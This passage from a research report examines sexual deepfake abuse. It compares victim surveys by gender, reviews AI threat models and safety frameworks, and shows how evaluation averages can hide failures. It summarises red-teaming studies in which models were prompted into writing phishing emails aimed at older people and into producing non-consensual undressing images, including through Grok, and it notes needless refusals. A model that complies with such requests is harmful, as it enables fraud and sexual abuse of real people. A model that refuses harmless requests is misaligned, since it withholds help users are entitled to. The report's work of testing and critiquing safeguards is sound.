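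Surveys miss victims who don't know about the pictures, and these are probably more often women than men, because a blackmailer has to tell his victim about the picture, while someone who collects pictures of women does not. Women's true rate would match the 10.2% that men reported if about 17 women didn't know for every ten who did, and every male victim knew. That is possible, but a survey of victims can't test it.

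Offenders know whom they depicted, so their answers offer a partial check. In the same three-country survey, more of them admitted sharing images of men than of women, which we would not expect if most hidden victims were women. But a survey counts each offender once, however many people he has depicted. A man who secretly makes pictures of 60 women he follows online counts the same as a man who makes one picture of one man. Unaware victims may therefore explain much of the conflict between the sources, but nobody knows how much.

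### Blackmail and jokes aimed at men

Men may also report more abuse because offenders target them more often, in ways that leave few public images. Monash University's *New report uncovers perpetrator and victim perspectives on sexualised deepfake abuse* summarises interviews in which Flynn and colleagues found that offenders targeted men for money, humour and humiliation. Their aim in targeting women was more often to harm, control or sexualise them. A survey can count the threats and private jokes that searches of public websites miss.

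A rough calculation suggests that blackmail explains only some of the gap. The New Daily (2024) reports that 18.8% of Australian men and 13.1% of Australian women had experienced sextortion as adults, a difference of 5.7 points. Most of those cases probably involved real images or no images. If 13% of all the cases involved AI fakes, as in Thorn's survey of young Americans, that would be 2.4% of men and 1.7% of women, a gap of 0.7 points. If 41.4% involved manipulated material of any kind, as among Australian teenagers, the gap would be about 2.4 points.

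Blackmail of this kind would therefore account for between a tenth and two fifths of the 6.4 points in the RMIT survey. The share could be larger if blackmailers use fakes more often against men than against women.

Harmless jokes can't explain the rest. About 13% of the victims reported no effect on their lives. Even if all of them were men whose friends had made a silly picture, removing them would lower men's rate only from 10.2% to about 8.4%, still more than twice the rate for women. Jokes could still be part of the explanation if they had unintended effects. For example, a man who stopped seeing his friends because of a stag party joke would have reported damage to his relationships.

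It would help to know how many of the men had received a demand for money, and how many said the offender was a friend.

### Careless answers

When an experience is rare, a few careless answers can badly distort a survey's results. Suppose 1% of respondents misread the question or click without thinking, and so report abuse that never happened. If 2.2% of all respondents report abuse, nearly half of those reports would be false, compared with about one in seven if 7% report it.

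Mistakes that men and women make equally often would raise both rates by about the same amount, so they could not produce the gap. If 3.8% of each sex had actually suffered the abuse, about 6.7% of the unaffected men and none of the unaffected women would have to report it falsely. Such a large difference in false reporting is hard to believe without direct evidence, though a smaller one may well exist.

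YouGov removed bots and people who answered too quickly from the 2023 survey, and checked written answers by hand. The sequence of questions also guarded against random clicking, because someone clicking at random would have had to say yes several times in a row. But a respondent who said yes to everything as a joke could have passed all these checks. Such respondents would also claim to be offenders, and men in that survey were indeed more than twice as likely as women to say they had made a sexual deepfake or threatened to share one.

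That pattern could also appear if real victims retaliate, as Henry suggested when a similar overlap appeared in the sextortion survey, so it doesn't prove that the men answered carelessly. Researchers could test for carelessness by asking about something impossible and counting how many self-described victims say it has happened to them. Until someone does, the possibility of careless answers is a good reason to doubt the exact size of the gap, but it doesn't explain well why the gap exists.

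### What counts as a deepfake victim

A collection of images includes only pictures that someone has posted, whereas a survey may also include threats and pictures that nobody else has seen, so some of the conflict comes from comparing different acts. The fairest comparison is with survey respondents who said that someone had shared a deepfake of them. In the 2023 survey, 1.5% of men and 1.0% of women said this. It was the smallest difference between men and women for any of the acts, and the true rates could have been equal. Women were far less than 95% of the victims of sharing, perhaps because "sharing" included sending a picture to one person.

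Researchers also use different definitions. Henry (2026), in *AI Tech Abuse*, includes threats to share a sexual deepfake, and Flynn and colleagues also include threats to create one. Zara, whose friend threatened to make fake naked pictures of her, is a victim by Flynn and colleagues' definition, but might not be by Henry's if her friend never made the pictures.

Victims also have to recognise that AI was involved. Only 28.1% of respondents in 2023 knew even a little about deepfake pornography, and men were almost twice as likely as women to call themselves "quite familiar" with it. A woman who had never heard of deepfakes might have reported an altered video but answered "don't know" when asked whether it was one, and the researchers would have left her out. This may be why men in that survey were 2.2 times as likely as women to report that someone had made a deepfake of them, but only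 1.4 times as likely to report altered sexual images of any kind.

Surveys of teenagers don't show the same excess of male victims. *Prevalence of Generative Artificial Intelligence Sexualized Image Interactions by Adolescents* (2025), an American survey of people aged 13 to 17, found that victimisation was mostly similar across genders. Cubitt and colleagues also found little difference between Australian boys and girls when AI was involved in sharing sexual images. Applying the adult ratio to a school would therefore be a mistake. The abuse teenagers experience may be different, since much of it comes from classmates, but the survey questions also differed.

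### Shame and the decision to complain

If shame makes men more reluctant than women to admit that they were victims, the true gap is larger than the survey's 6.4 points, and if women are more reluctant, it is smaller. For shame alone to produce the gap, about 63% of female victims would have to hide the abuse from an anonymous questionnaire while every male victim admitted it.

People may also leave a survey because the subject is painful. Respondents in 2023 learned the topic at the start and could stop at any time. In Australia, which had the highest completion rate, 11% of those who qualified didn't finish. That is about three times the share of respondents who reported deepfake abuse. Most people who quit probably had ordinary reasons, such as boredom with an 18-minute questionnaire, but they could include many victims.

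Shame has a much clearer effect on complaints. In a 2017 survey published by eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, 76% of victims of image-based abuse had taken no action. Some of them felt embarrassed (18%) or ashamed (11%), but more thought that acting wouldn't change anything (29%) or didn't know what to do (22%), and 11% said the abuse had not affected them. A low number of complaints can therefore mean that victims are ashamed, have no confidence in the available help, or don't need any.

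Young people are also unlikely to contact an official service. Kate Chaney's *AI now used in one in four cases* (2026), an MP's website summary of the Australian survey of teenagers, reports that only 13.2% of victims had told an authority or support service, and more than a third had told nobody. These figures cover online sexual victimisation with and without AI.

In the invented town, most complainants were women because women complained four times as readily as men. At real services, the sex of the complainants depends a great deal on what kind of help the service offers. Most sextortion reports to the Australian regulator come from males, but a service that mainly removes images from pornographic websites would probably hear from far more women.

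The best-supported explanation is that men and women often suffer different kinds of abuse, and that public websites mostly show the kind aimed at women. Different definitions explain some of the remaining disagreement between sources, and victims who never learn of the abuse may explain a good deal more. Shame and careless answers make every estimate less certain, but neither alone is likely to have produced the male majority in the surveys.

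### What each count can supply to a threat model

Humane Intelligence's *Digital violence, real world harm*, a review published by the British government, says that intimate image abuse disproportionately affects women, girls and LGBTQI+ people, and increasingly boys and young men. Whether that is true of women depends on the measure. Women are the majority in public images and tend to report worse injuries, but they were a minority of those who reported AI-generated abuse in both adult surveys. Threat modelers need to decide which quantity matters before choosing a source.

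| Source | What it can supply | Who or what it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of the public | The number of people affected, including those who received private threats | Victims who don't know, and small groups such as politicians |
| Collection of online images | The volume of material and where people post it | Private chats, and threats with no published image |
| Complaints to a service | The demand for help, and how urgent it is | Victims who tell nobody or go elsewhere |
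| Fraud reports | The money that victims lost | Small payments that victims never report, and injuries other than financial loss |

Surveys can also identify risks that images don't show. A researcher counting images usually can't tell whether the person depicted is disabled or what language she speaks at home. Henry's team found higher rates among younger people, disabled people and people from culturally and linguistically diverse backgrounds. The 2017 Australian research had already found that one in two disabled respondents had experienced image-based abuse.

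Image counts are more useful than surveys for deciding how many moderators a website needs. If one woman appears in 5,000 pictures, a survey would count her once, but moderators have to deal with every picture. Counsellors need to know how many people will contact them, and complaints can show this more directly than surveys or image counts. For a bank, the important figure may be the money lost.

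The worst mistakes come from combining counts that measure different things. In the invented town, 140 of the 2,000 people (7%) are victims, and women appear in 95% of the images. An analyst who applied that 95% to the 140 victims would conclude that 133 were women and seven were men. In fact, 40 are women and 100 are men, so a warning campaign based on the analyst's estimate would overlook 93 of the men.

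## What AI threat models say about offenders and victims

People who design safeguards for AI systems often start from a general document about misuse. Such a document may mention women and children in one paragraph and then recommend the same measures for everybody. That can be sensible, but to judge whether it is, a reader needs to know whether the document covers offenders' motives and different groups of victims, whether it recognises differences in exposure or severity, and whether those differences change any decision.

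A plan's descriptions of victims matter most for their effect on decisions. A plan treats victims as interchangeable if someone could delete every reference to women, boys or former partners without changing a threshold, a priority or a safeguard, however sympathetic those references are.

Readers can easily tell when a threat model leaves out a harm altogether. A plan for preventing biological attacks, for example, clearly doesn't cover sexual deepfakes, so they know to look elsewhere. But a company that sets one target for all sexual deepfakes may believe it has dealt with the problem, even if the remaining failures mostly hurt schoolchildren.

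### Sorting misuse by the offender's goal

Marchal and colleagues at Google considered motive crucial for judging how severe the consequences of misuse are and for choosing countermeasures. They sorted 191 cases from press reports published between January 2023 and March 2024 into 16 possible goals. They recorded only the main goal of each case, and often had to infer it from the context. Because the reports are from that period, the taxonomy is now more useful as a way of recording misuse than as a description of current misuse.

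Their counts show that people made sexual images for quite different reasons.

| Apparent goal | Sexual images of adults | Sexual images of children |
|---|---|---|
| Profit | 11 | 2 |
| Harassment | 8 | 4 |
| Fraud | 2 | 0 |
| Child abuse | 0 | 3 |
| Influencing opinion | 1 | 0 |

Harassment is the recorded goal in 12 of these 31 entries. A reader who looked only at harassment cases, about 6% of the whole collection, would miss most of the sexual images. Many of the other entries are listed under profit because someone sold fake videos of celebrities or charged customers to undress people in photographs. Each case has only one recorded goal, so the motives of the customers who chose the victims don't appear.

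Marchal and colleagues also grouped goals, methods and targets into strategies. One was bullying private individuals or journalists with sexual images, and another was sextortion using pictures from social media. These strategies come close to abuse pathways, which combine a motive, the victims it leads to and the means the offender uses. The researchers suggested that different strategies might need different countermeasures, but they did not estimate exposure or severity for any group.

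In most of the harassment cases from press reports, offenders had made sexual images of women or girls, and none of these victims was male. But many men report this abuse in surveys, so a company that planned only for the victims in the press reports would probably overlook jokes and blackmail aimed at men.

### Estimating how likely misuse is

*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) sets out a method for judging how likely people are to misuse an AI system for a particular purpose. The name stands for plausibility, performance and observed use. Researchers first test whether the system can do the harmful task at all, then measure how well, cheaply and reliably it does the task compared with other tools. Finally, they look for evidence that people are using it that way.

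Goldstein and Sastry recommend that studies of observed use look at what people do with the system, who those people are and how often they do it. The list leaves out victims. Goldstein and Sastry mention people the system might harm mainly in an ethical remark that a company may fail to respect these people's autonomy if it leaves them out of decisions about releasing the system.

The method can still be used to study particular victims, because researchers choose which harmful purpose to test. Suppose a company defines the purpose as making a convincing sexual image of a real person. A generator that produces poor likenesses will seem fairly safe. The same generator could look dangerous if the company defines the purpose as frightening a teenager into paying within an hour, because a poor likeness may be good enough and speed matters more.

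How much AI adds beyond other tools also depends on the offender. Someone already good at photo editing gains little from an image generator, while a 14-year-old without that skill gains a great deal. An average across both would understate how much the generator adds to the danger from classmates.

Goldstein and Sastry warn that analysts often misjudge who will misuse a technology. In the 1980s, American officials worried that publishing encryption code would help the Soviet Union break into US networks. Instead, criminals used encryption to hide offences such as child sexual abuse. A company that expects only anonymous strangers to misuse its image generator could similarly overlook husbands and classmates.

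The method is mainly about likelihood. The paper says that observed misuse can also help researchers judge severity, but it offers no way to compare injuries between groups.

### Women and children in the International AI Safety Report

The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* gives victims much more attention. Bengio and colleagues divide harms to individuals into defamation, psychological abuse or bullying, fraud, and blackmail, and note that bullying victims are often children. They write that sexual deepfakes disproportionately target women and girls, including in abuse by intimate partners, and that most nudification apps are explicitly for use on women.

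Their table defines blackmail as a threat to release images unless the victim meets financial demands, although the text also mentions demands for secrets and nude images. Anyone who relied on the table would miss demands for nude images, the kind teenage girls face most often.

They discuss countermeasures such as warning labels, detection tools, watermarks and filters. They observe that detection cannot solve the whole problem, because some material does harm even when people know it is synthetic. A reliable warning could therefore do more against voice-clone fraud than against sexual deepfakes. Still, they do not prioritize any group of victims over another when discussing synthetic content.

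The International AI Safety Report 2026 sets no thresholds because its task was to summarise evidence, and it deliberately makes no policy recommendations. It narrows its scope to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and leaves out subjects such as bias and privacy, which the 2025 edition covered. It still includes sexual deepfakes, although an offender can make one without a frontier model.

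### American and European guidance

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes voluntary guidance on managing AI risks. Its 2024 *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* lists twelve risks, including obscene, degrading or abusive content. NIST says that non-consensual intimate images disproportionately affect women and sexual minorities, and that they can worsen victims' mental health and lead to suicidal thoughts. The profile also covers synthetic abuse images of children.

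NIST's guidance covers sexual deepfakes and recognises that they harm some groups more than others. It also advises organisations to identify groups that a system might affect, partly by talking to them. But it sets no separate standard for protecting women, sexual minorities or children from sexual deepfakes, so a company could follow the advice by running one test on a mixed set of requests.

In a separate draft from January 2025 on deliberate misuse of powerful models, NIST asks developers to consider who might misuse a model and how. The most detailed guidance is on chemical, biological and cyber threats. The approach could work for sexual deepfakes if developers described former partners and blackmailers separately, but that would be up to them.

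The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, helps companies show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most advanced models. Companies that sign up to this chapter must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The code also gives child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images as examples of content that may create a systemic risk, meaning one with large-scale effects.

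The code lists the motivation of malicious actors and the vulnerability of particular groups among the factors for companies to consider. A company that judged sexual deepfakes to be a systemic risk would therefore have good reason to study boys facing blackmail separately from women whose pictures appear on public websites. But the code would not require that analysis if the company concluded that its model poses no systemic risk of this kind.

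### Frontier safety frameworks

A frontier safety framework is a company's plan for managing the risks of its most capable models. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. Most frameworks set capability thresholds, and a company is supposed to add safeguards when it finds that a model has reached one.

The 2025 versions of Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's safety plans concentrated on very large harms. Anthropic's thresholds covered help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and AI that could automate AI research. OpenAI tracked biological and chemical threats, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. Google DeepMind covered similar dangers and added harmful manipulation. None of the three had a threshold for sexual deepfakes. The companies revise these plans often, so later versions may differ.

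OpenAI's 2025 framework defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Financial sextortion has led to dozens of known deaths among American boys, and many of those cases probably involved no AI. Sexual deepfakes may cause enormous distress in total, but it is spread across many people in separate incidents. A framework designed to prevent a single catastrophe will leave out such harms even if the people who wrote it take them seriously.

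These frameworks also describe offenders mainly by their skills. For example, a company may ask whether its model could help a novice make a biological weapon. This is a sensible question because very few people can make one without help. Asking about skill is much less useful for sexual deepfakes, which require almost none.

The frameworks can reasonably treat victims alike for the risks they cover. Someone who releases a contagious pathogen can't control whom it infects, and a developer doesn't need to know who would die first to decide that a model shouldn't help. Manipulation is a possible exception, since some people may be easier to exploit than others.

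### Starting from the abuse

Among work by researchers who study abuse directly, *Addressing the intersection of misogyny targeted hate and violent extremism* (2026), from ISD, a think tank that studies extremism, comes closest to separating motives and victims thoroughly. Its taxonomy has five categories: online harassment, impersonation, intimate image abuse, sexual extortion, and control of someone's accounts. It also has indicators for perpetrators, their intent and their targets. It describes one form of sexual extortion in which perpetrators try to make the victim self-harm because of supremacist beliefs. A safeguard that checked only for demands for money or pictures would miss this form.

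Ding and colleagues drew on more than a hundred sources for their 2026 map of 11 kinds of technology that help people make, spread, find, support or profit from sexual deepfakes. The map includes less obvious participants, such as search engines, advertisers and payment companies. It doesn't sort offenders by motive, although motive affects which of these companies can help prevent abuse. A payment company could refuse to serve a paid nudification website, but that would not stop a man who runs a free model on his own computer.

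The paper's terminology also has a gap. The paper counts threats as part of the abuse, but a note on terms limits these to threats made for financial gain. That wording would exclude Zara, whose friend wanted no money, though the broader description elsewhere in the paper would include her.

The map shows that technology itself can influence who becomes a victim. One early undressing app could not produce images of men because its makers had trained it only on pictures of women. Averaging test results across photographs of both sexes would have understated its danger to women.

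Ding and colleagues used the map to examine 63 laws from 44 American states. The vast majority targeted individual offenders, and only five explicitly targeted companies that supply the technology. A law against nudification services, such as the one Minnesota passed in May 2026, could also protect victims who never learn that a picture exists.

The review by Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that tests AI systems, covers the help available to victims. Skeadas (2026), in *Generative AI fuels alarming surge in intimate image abuse*, describes workshops in Nigeria and Colombia with 40 participants, including police, policymakers and people who support victims. Participants pointed out that a victim who shares a device with the offender may not be able to seek help safely. Online tools can also exclude rural victims without reliable internet access, and victims in a crisis may want to talk to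 a person.

The review recommends tools that guide victims towards human support and reporting systems that are safe by default. It also calls for common standards across the industry, partly because victims often have to report the same picture to several websites. MLex's *AI-generated image abuse poses cross-border enforcement challenges, UK review finds* (2025) summarises the review's similar concern about fragmented regulation. A shared reporting standard would help most victims, provided it let a victim explain that the offender can read her messages.

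*Shattering Lives and Myths*, a report on image-based sexual abuse, rejects the phrase "revenge porn" and argues that the focus must be on the harm to victims, not the offender's motive. That is the right focus for naming the abuse and judging how serious it is, since a woman's injury is no smaller if the offender was joking. But motive can help predict whom an offender will choose and where he will send the picture, which a company needs to know before the injury happens.

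### The documents compared

| Document | Offender's motive | Victim groups | Differences in exposure or severity | Effect on decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marchal and colleagues, 2024 | Sixteen goals | Women, girls, celebrities and journalists | Links motive to severity, with no estimates by group | Suggests measures for each strategy |
| Goldstein and Sastry, 2024 | Intentions in general | None specified | None specified | None by group |
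| Bengio and colleagues, 2026 | Several criminal aims | Women, girls and children | Higher exposure of women and girls | None by group in the discussion of synthetic content |
| NIST profile, 2024 | Little detail | Women, sexual minorities and children | Disproportionate harm | No separate standard |
| EU code, 2025 | A factor to consider | Vulnerable groups in general | Left to the company | Possible, if the company finds a systemic risk |
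| Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks, 2025 | Mainly skill, not motive | None for sexual deepfakes | None for sexual deepfakes | No threshold for this abuse |
| Ding and colleagues, 2026 | Financial gain, in the definition of threats | Women and girls | Higher exposure of women and girls | Measures vary by technology |
| Humane Intelligence, 2025 | Organised by institution, not motive | Women, girls, LGBTQI+ people, boys and young men | Different barriers to getting help | Changes to support and reporting |

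Several of these documents name the groups most often targeted, so it is too strong to claim that AI threat models treat all victims as identical. But they rarely use those differences to set a threshold or decide which safeguard comes first. The company frameworks, by contrast, omit sexual deepfakes and so contain no judgement about how to weigh the victims.

### Whether usage policies fill the gap

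AI companies can reasonably reply that a frontier framework is the wrong place to look for details about offenders and victims. They also have usage policies that restrict what customers may do, and product safety teams that build filters and respond to complaints. Marchal and colleagues note that companies generally prohibit sexual images of children and non-consensual sexual images of adults, regardless of how anyone uses them. A uniform ban is appropriate because no motive would make such an image acceptable.

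Current practice already separates victims by age. American law requires online services that discover apparent child sexual abuse material to report it to NCMEC, but imposes no equivalent duty for sexual deepfakes of adults. Marchal and colleagues put sexual images of children in a separate category, partly because safety teams treat them differently. Companies can therefore give one group extra protection without weakening the general ban.

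A ban also has to be enforced, and the evidence on enforcement is less reassuring. Skeadas cites a survey of people who had reported intimate image abuse to social media platforms. More than half received no update, and half of those who did get a response learned that the platform did not consider the images a violation of its rules. The survey shows that a written prohibition can leave many victims without help, though it doesn't measure how well AI developers enforce their own policies.

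Another weakness of older moderation systems is that many work by recognising copies of already reported images, so they don't help the first victim of a newly made fake. An image generator's filter could stop the fake earlier, but only if the product team had tested the filter on the kind of request the offender makes.

Outsiders usually can't see how product teams set their priorities. A team may already treat threats against teenagers as urgent, or check what happens when a husband claims that his wife has consented, without publishing this. If a company's public framework omits these details, that is therefore only weak evidence that the company ignores them. To settle the question, the company could name the team responsible for sexual deepfakes in its framework and publish how that team prioritizes cases, without putting deepfakes beside biological weapons.

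## What safety evaluations measure and what averages conceal

To test whether its filter would stop a boy from making a fake nude image of a classmate, a product team must write test requests, choose the people they depict, grade what the system produces and combine the grades into a score. A group of victims can be left out at any of these steps, and readers of the final score won't be able to tell.

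### From the request to the score

Testers only find failures in the kinds of abuse they think to test. *BODYBENCH* (Qiwei, Abdel Magid et al., 2026) examined software that is supposed to protect photographs from AI editing by adding noise too faint to see. Earlier tests of such software used harmless edits, such as moving a person to a gaming convention, and most of the people in the photographs appeared only from the chest up. Good scores on those tests were therefore little evidence of protection against nudification. Of the four methods *BODYBENCH* tested against nudification, only one protected pictures well, and only if the exact part of the picture the offender would change had been correctly predicted.

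Who is depicted in a test matters as much as what is requested. Raza (2026), in *The Deepfakes We Missed*, argues that research on detecting deepfakes still concentrates on public figures because researchers in 2017 to 2019 expected political disinformation. The main harms since 2022 have been intimate images made by peers, voice-clone scams and emotional fraud. A detector could do very well on videos of presidents and still fail to detect a clone of a grandson's voice on a noisy phone call.

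Software usually does the grading, which spares people from looking at thousands of abusive pictures. Qiwei and colleagues found that two common measures, which compare images pixel by pixel, had almost no relationship with whether a protection had prevented nudity (correlations of -0.16 and -0.18, where 0 means no relationship). A protection could score well by changing the background colours while the person still appeared naked. The researchers' own measures check for exposed body parts and skin, whether the picture is convincing, and whether the face is recognisable. These measures are much better, but they could still miss abusive images that show no nudity.

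An average can hide a group's results even when the testers included that group. *BODYBENCH* uses 648 AI-generated adults, half of them women, from 27 nationalities, but its tables give only overall means. The best method scored 0.951 out of 1, which could mean 0.951 for both women and men, or 1 for men and 0.902 for women. *ACE* (2025), which tests a way of removing unwanted abilities from image generators, also used equal numbers of male and female images and reported an average. Both teams already had the data to report results for men and women separately with little extra work. Comparing nationalities would be harder, since *BODYBENCH* has only 24 pictures for each.

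### A low failure rate with private people unprotected

The photo-editing product in the earlier example fulfilled 10 of 200 requests for sexual images of real people, an attack success rate of 5%. Suppose its filter compares faces with a list of celebrities, and the testers mostly asked for celebrities because their pictures were easy to find.

| People in the test requests | Requests | Fulfilled | Attack success rate |
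|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrities | 188 | 0 | 0% |
| Private people | 12 | 10 | 83% |
| Everyone | 200 | 10 | 5% |

The 5% is correct, but it is a weighted average, and the testers chose the weights:

overall rate = (share of celebrities × their rate) + (share of private people × their rate)

In this test the shares were 94% and 6%. On the 4chan board that Cui and colleagues studied, 55.8% of the deepfakes depicted people who weren't celebrities. The same product would fulfil about 46% of requests with that mix, and about 80% if only 3.6% of requests showed recognisable people, as in a study of image-editing requests from July 2026.

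Twelve requests are also too few to measure the failure rate precisely. The true rate for private people could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 95%, and even 55% is alarming enough to act on. But even if the product had refused all twelve requests, its true failure rate could still be as high as 22%. A team that wants to be fairly sure the rate is below 1% needs to test about 300 requests depicting private people and see no failures.

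### What users asked image-editing models to do

The July study, *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), examined a large website where developers share AI models and let visitors try them in free demonstrations. The researchers, who work with AI Forensics, first had a language model read the code of popular demonstrations. Only 3% showed any sign that their creators had added a check on the images produced, and none checked the requests.

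They then tested nine models behind prominent image-editing demonstrations, giving each the same AI-generated picture and one plain request to undress the person in it. Seven complied. This is good evidence that many of the models had no effective safeguard, but one picture can't show whether they treat women and men, or young and old adults, differently. One request per model also can't show how often any of them would refuse.

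To learn what people wanted from image-editing tools, Bouchaud and Semenzin put demos online and recorded the requests for a week. Every user got an error message, so the experiment produced no images. They collected 1,081 distinct requests in 33 languages, of which 73% were sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% sought to undress or otherwise sexualise someone in the picture the user had supplied, and 95% of those people were women. That is roughly 620 requests about women and 33 about everyone else. About 53 requests, or 6.7% of the sexual ones, targeted a minor.

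The 95% measures what users asked for, not how often a safeguard fails, so the two experiments together don't show that the models protect women worse than men. Suppose a filter blocked 90% of the requests about women and half of those about men. Users would still obtain about 62 images of women and 16 of men, even though the filter protected women far better.

The percentages are also less certain than they look. The researchers chose not to keep account details, so a few persistent users may have sent many of the requests, rewording them after each error message. Some of the pictures may have shown AI-generated people. An AI model classified the requests, and the researchers checked only a sample by hand. They consider the 73% a minimum for such demonstrations because they hadn't advertised theirs as sexual, but it may have disproportionately attracted users whose requests other products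 had refused. These uncertainties are unlikely to overturn the finding about women, which agrees with collections of public images and with the 33-fold gap that Shultz found among politicians.

In August, AI Forensics reported building a prototype that automatically finds demos that can make such images. A website could run a similar test on everything it hosts. If the test used images of a varied set of AI-generated adults, it could also show whether a safeguard worked for only some of them.

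### Scam emails sent to older volunteers

Most safety evaluations assess only the model's answers. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) also measured whether those answers worked on people. The researchers first gave six leading language models the same 40 requests for scam messages aimed at older people, for a total of 240 tests. Some requests stated a criminal purpose, while others hid it or claimed a legitimate one. An AI grader counted any usable scam message as a safety failure, even if the model had labelled it educational.

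Four of the six models were at least 70% susceptible to one or more of the four types of request. The models from Anthropic and OpenAI were the most resistant. Companies have since replaced all six, so the results are a poor guide to current products.

For the second part, Heiding and Lermen worked with Reuters journalists and sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers in California. The volunteers had agreed to take part in a study of emails, which an ethics board had approved. Anyone who clicked a link was taken to a page explaining the experiment. Twelve people clicked, which is 11% of the volunteers, or a rate of 4.5% per email sent. The rate per person is more useful to a charity that advises older people, and the rate per email is more useful to someone estimating how many emails a fraudster must send.

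With so few volunteers, the true rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 18%. Clicking is also only the first step towards losing money. One person who clicked, a retired physician aged 85, said he had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but his bank had declined the transaction. The experiment would have counted his click the same way if his bank had been less careful.

The two parts of the study measured different things. Anthropic's model was among the most resistant to the requests, yet one of the 22 emails it had written drew a click, while none of DeepSeek's 40 did. A single click is too little evidence to conclude that it is more dangerous than DeepSeek's model. The volunteers also received only nine different emails, according to the Reuters account in Carrier Management (2025), so one unusually tempting offer could change a model's ranking. But a model that seldom helps a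 fraudster can still write an effective message when it does.

Heiding and Lermen conclude that current safeguards fail to protect the people most vulnerable to fraud. Their evidence supports the claim that the safeguards often failed. It can't show that older people are more vulnerable to these emails, because no younger adults received them. It also can't show that the models helped more readily with scams aimed at older people, because every request was for such a scam. Even with comparison groups, a count of clicks would not measure older people's larger losses, which are the best reason to worry about them.

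Researchers could hardly run a similar experiment with sexual deepfakes, because it would subject volunteers to the harm being studied. Evidence of how severe the harm is therefore has to come from existing victims.

### Whether safeguards protect people equally

The cleanest way to test whether models protect some groups more than others is to repeat a request and change only the person it targets. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) did this by inserting each of 41 groups into 800 requests for hateful or demeaning text, for a total of 32,800 requests. Among the ten religious groups, models refused most often when the target was Jewish or Muslim and least often when the target was Taoist. Most of the models also refused more often to demean transgender people than to demean other men and women, although GPT-4o showed no significant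 difference by gender.

Those models date from 2024, and hateful writing is a different problem from sexual images. The study still shows that a safeguard may detect an abusive request about one person and miss the same request about another, a difference that an overall refusal rate would have hidden.

*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) compared 21 language models that anyone can download and found weaker protection against attacks on disabled people. One small model gave harmful answers to 8.99% of hateful requests about mental disability, the highest rate for any group in the study. In a better-protected model, the rates were 0.20% for women and 0.05% for LGBTQ people. The rate for women was four times as high, but that ratio alone can exaggerate the gap, which amounts to fewer than two harmful answers per thousand requests.

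If a test includes more hateful requests about one group than another, models will seem to refuse requests about that group more often, even if they treat both groups alike. Al Hasan and Biswas adjusted for this, and the correction reached about two percentage points in one model. Grading caused more trouble because their two AI judges largely agreed about when a model had needlessly refused a harmless request but often disagreed about which answers were harmful.

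A model that refuses many requests can still be unsafe. One model refused 40.7% of the harmless requests in a benchmark but still gave harmful answers to 11.7% of the toxic ones. Needless refusals can also hurt the group a safeguard is meant to protect. A model declined to respond to a message expressing pride in being Jewish, and a similar safeguard might refuse to tell a woman how to report a deepfake.

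There is less evidence about images. Castleman and Korolova (2025), in *Adultification Bias in LLMs and Text-to-Image Models*, studied a prejudice in which people see Black girls as older and more sexual than white girls of the same age. Two of the image generators they tested depicted Black girls as older and in more revealing clothes, while two others showed no similar bias. One model also refused sexualised requests about Black girls less often than requests about white or Asian girls, but the sample was small and the difference could be due to chance, so it would take a larger test to establish whether the safeguard was weaker for Black girls.

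Nudity detectors have a better-documented bias. Both *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) and *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* cite research in which detectors wrongly flagged women as sexual or explicit more often than men. These are false alarms, so they don't prove that the detectors overlook naked men. Developers should still check whether they do, because many products use a detector as the safeguard and many researchers use one as the grader.

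Suppose a generator makes 100 nude images of women and 100 of men, and its detector catches 95 of the images of women and 80 of the images of men. Five images of women and 20 of men get through. If the testers grade the results with the same detector, they will miss all 25 and report that the product never failed. A different detector, or a person checking a sample, would reveal both the failures and the difference between men and women.

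A safeguard may also cover women but not men. After the Grok episode, a reporter for The Verge uploaded photographs of himself, and the chatbot removed his clothes. His test couldn't show how Grok treated women, so the "maybe" in the title of Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* (2026) is justified. Such a gap would matter most to teenage boys and young men, whom blackmailers often target for money.

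Reuters varied the circumstances instead of the person. Its *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes how nine reporters asked Grok for sexualised images and told it that the people depicted had not consented. Grok fulfilled 45 of 55 requests (82%) in one round and 29 of 43 (67%) in another, according to Malwarebytes' *Grok continues producing sexualized images after promised fixes* (2026). The drop could be due to chance. But the test was well chosen because it specified the lack of consent, which a real offender knows about and an ordinary test picture doesn't show.

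### Benchmarks and system cards

A benchmark is a standard set of test requests used to compare systems. Some benchmarks let researchers report results by victim group. ToxiGen, one of the four that Al Hasan and Biswas used, contains hateful statements about identifiable groups, so they could separate attacks on disabled people from attacks on women. XSTest and OR-Bench, by contrast, mainly test whether a model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous, so a good result on them is weak evidence that the model would refuse to help a blackmailer.

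Companies often publish a system card with a new model, describing how they tested it. If a card gave a single refusal rate for all sexual content, readers couldn't tell whether the test included requests about real people, and many requests for erotic fiction might outweigh a few about classmates. The rate would be much more useful if the company also reported how many requests were for depictions of private people and how many of those the model fulfilled. The company could leave out the requests themselves, because publishing them might help offenders.

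Publishing results by group can lead companies to improve. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) recounts how the 2018 study *Gender Shades* tested commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. The software was almost always right about lighter-skinned men but wrong about darker-skinned women more than 30% of the time. A later study found that the companies named in *Gender Shades* had updated their software and substantially narrowed the gaps. But gender guesses are easier to test than sexual deepfakes, because a tester can check them on ordinary photographs without harming anyone.

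### What testers may not do

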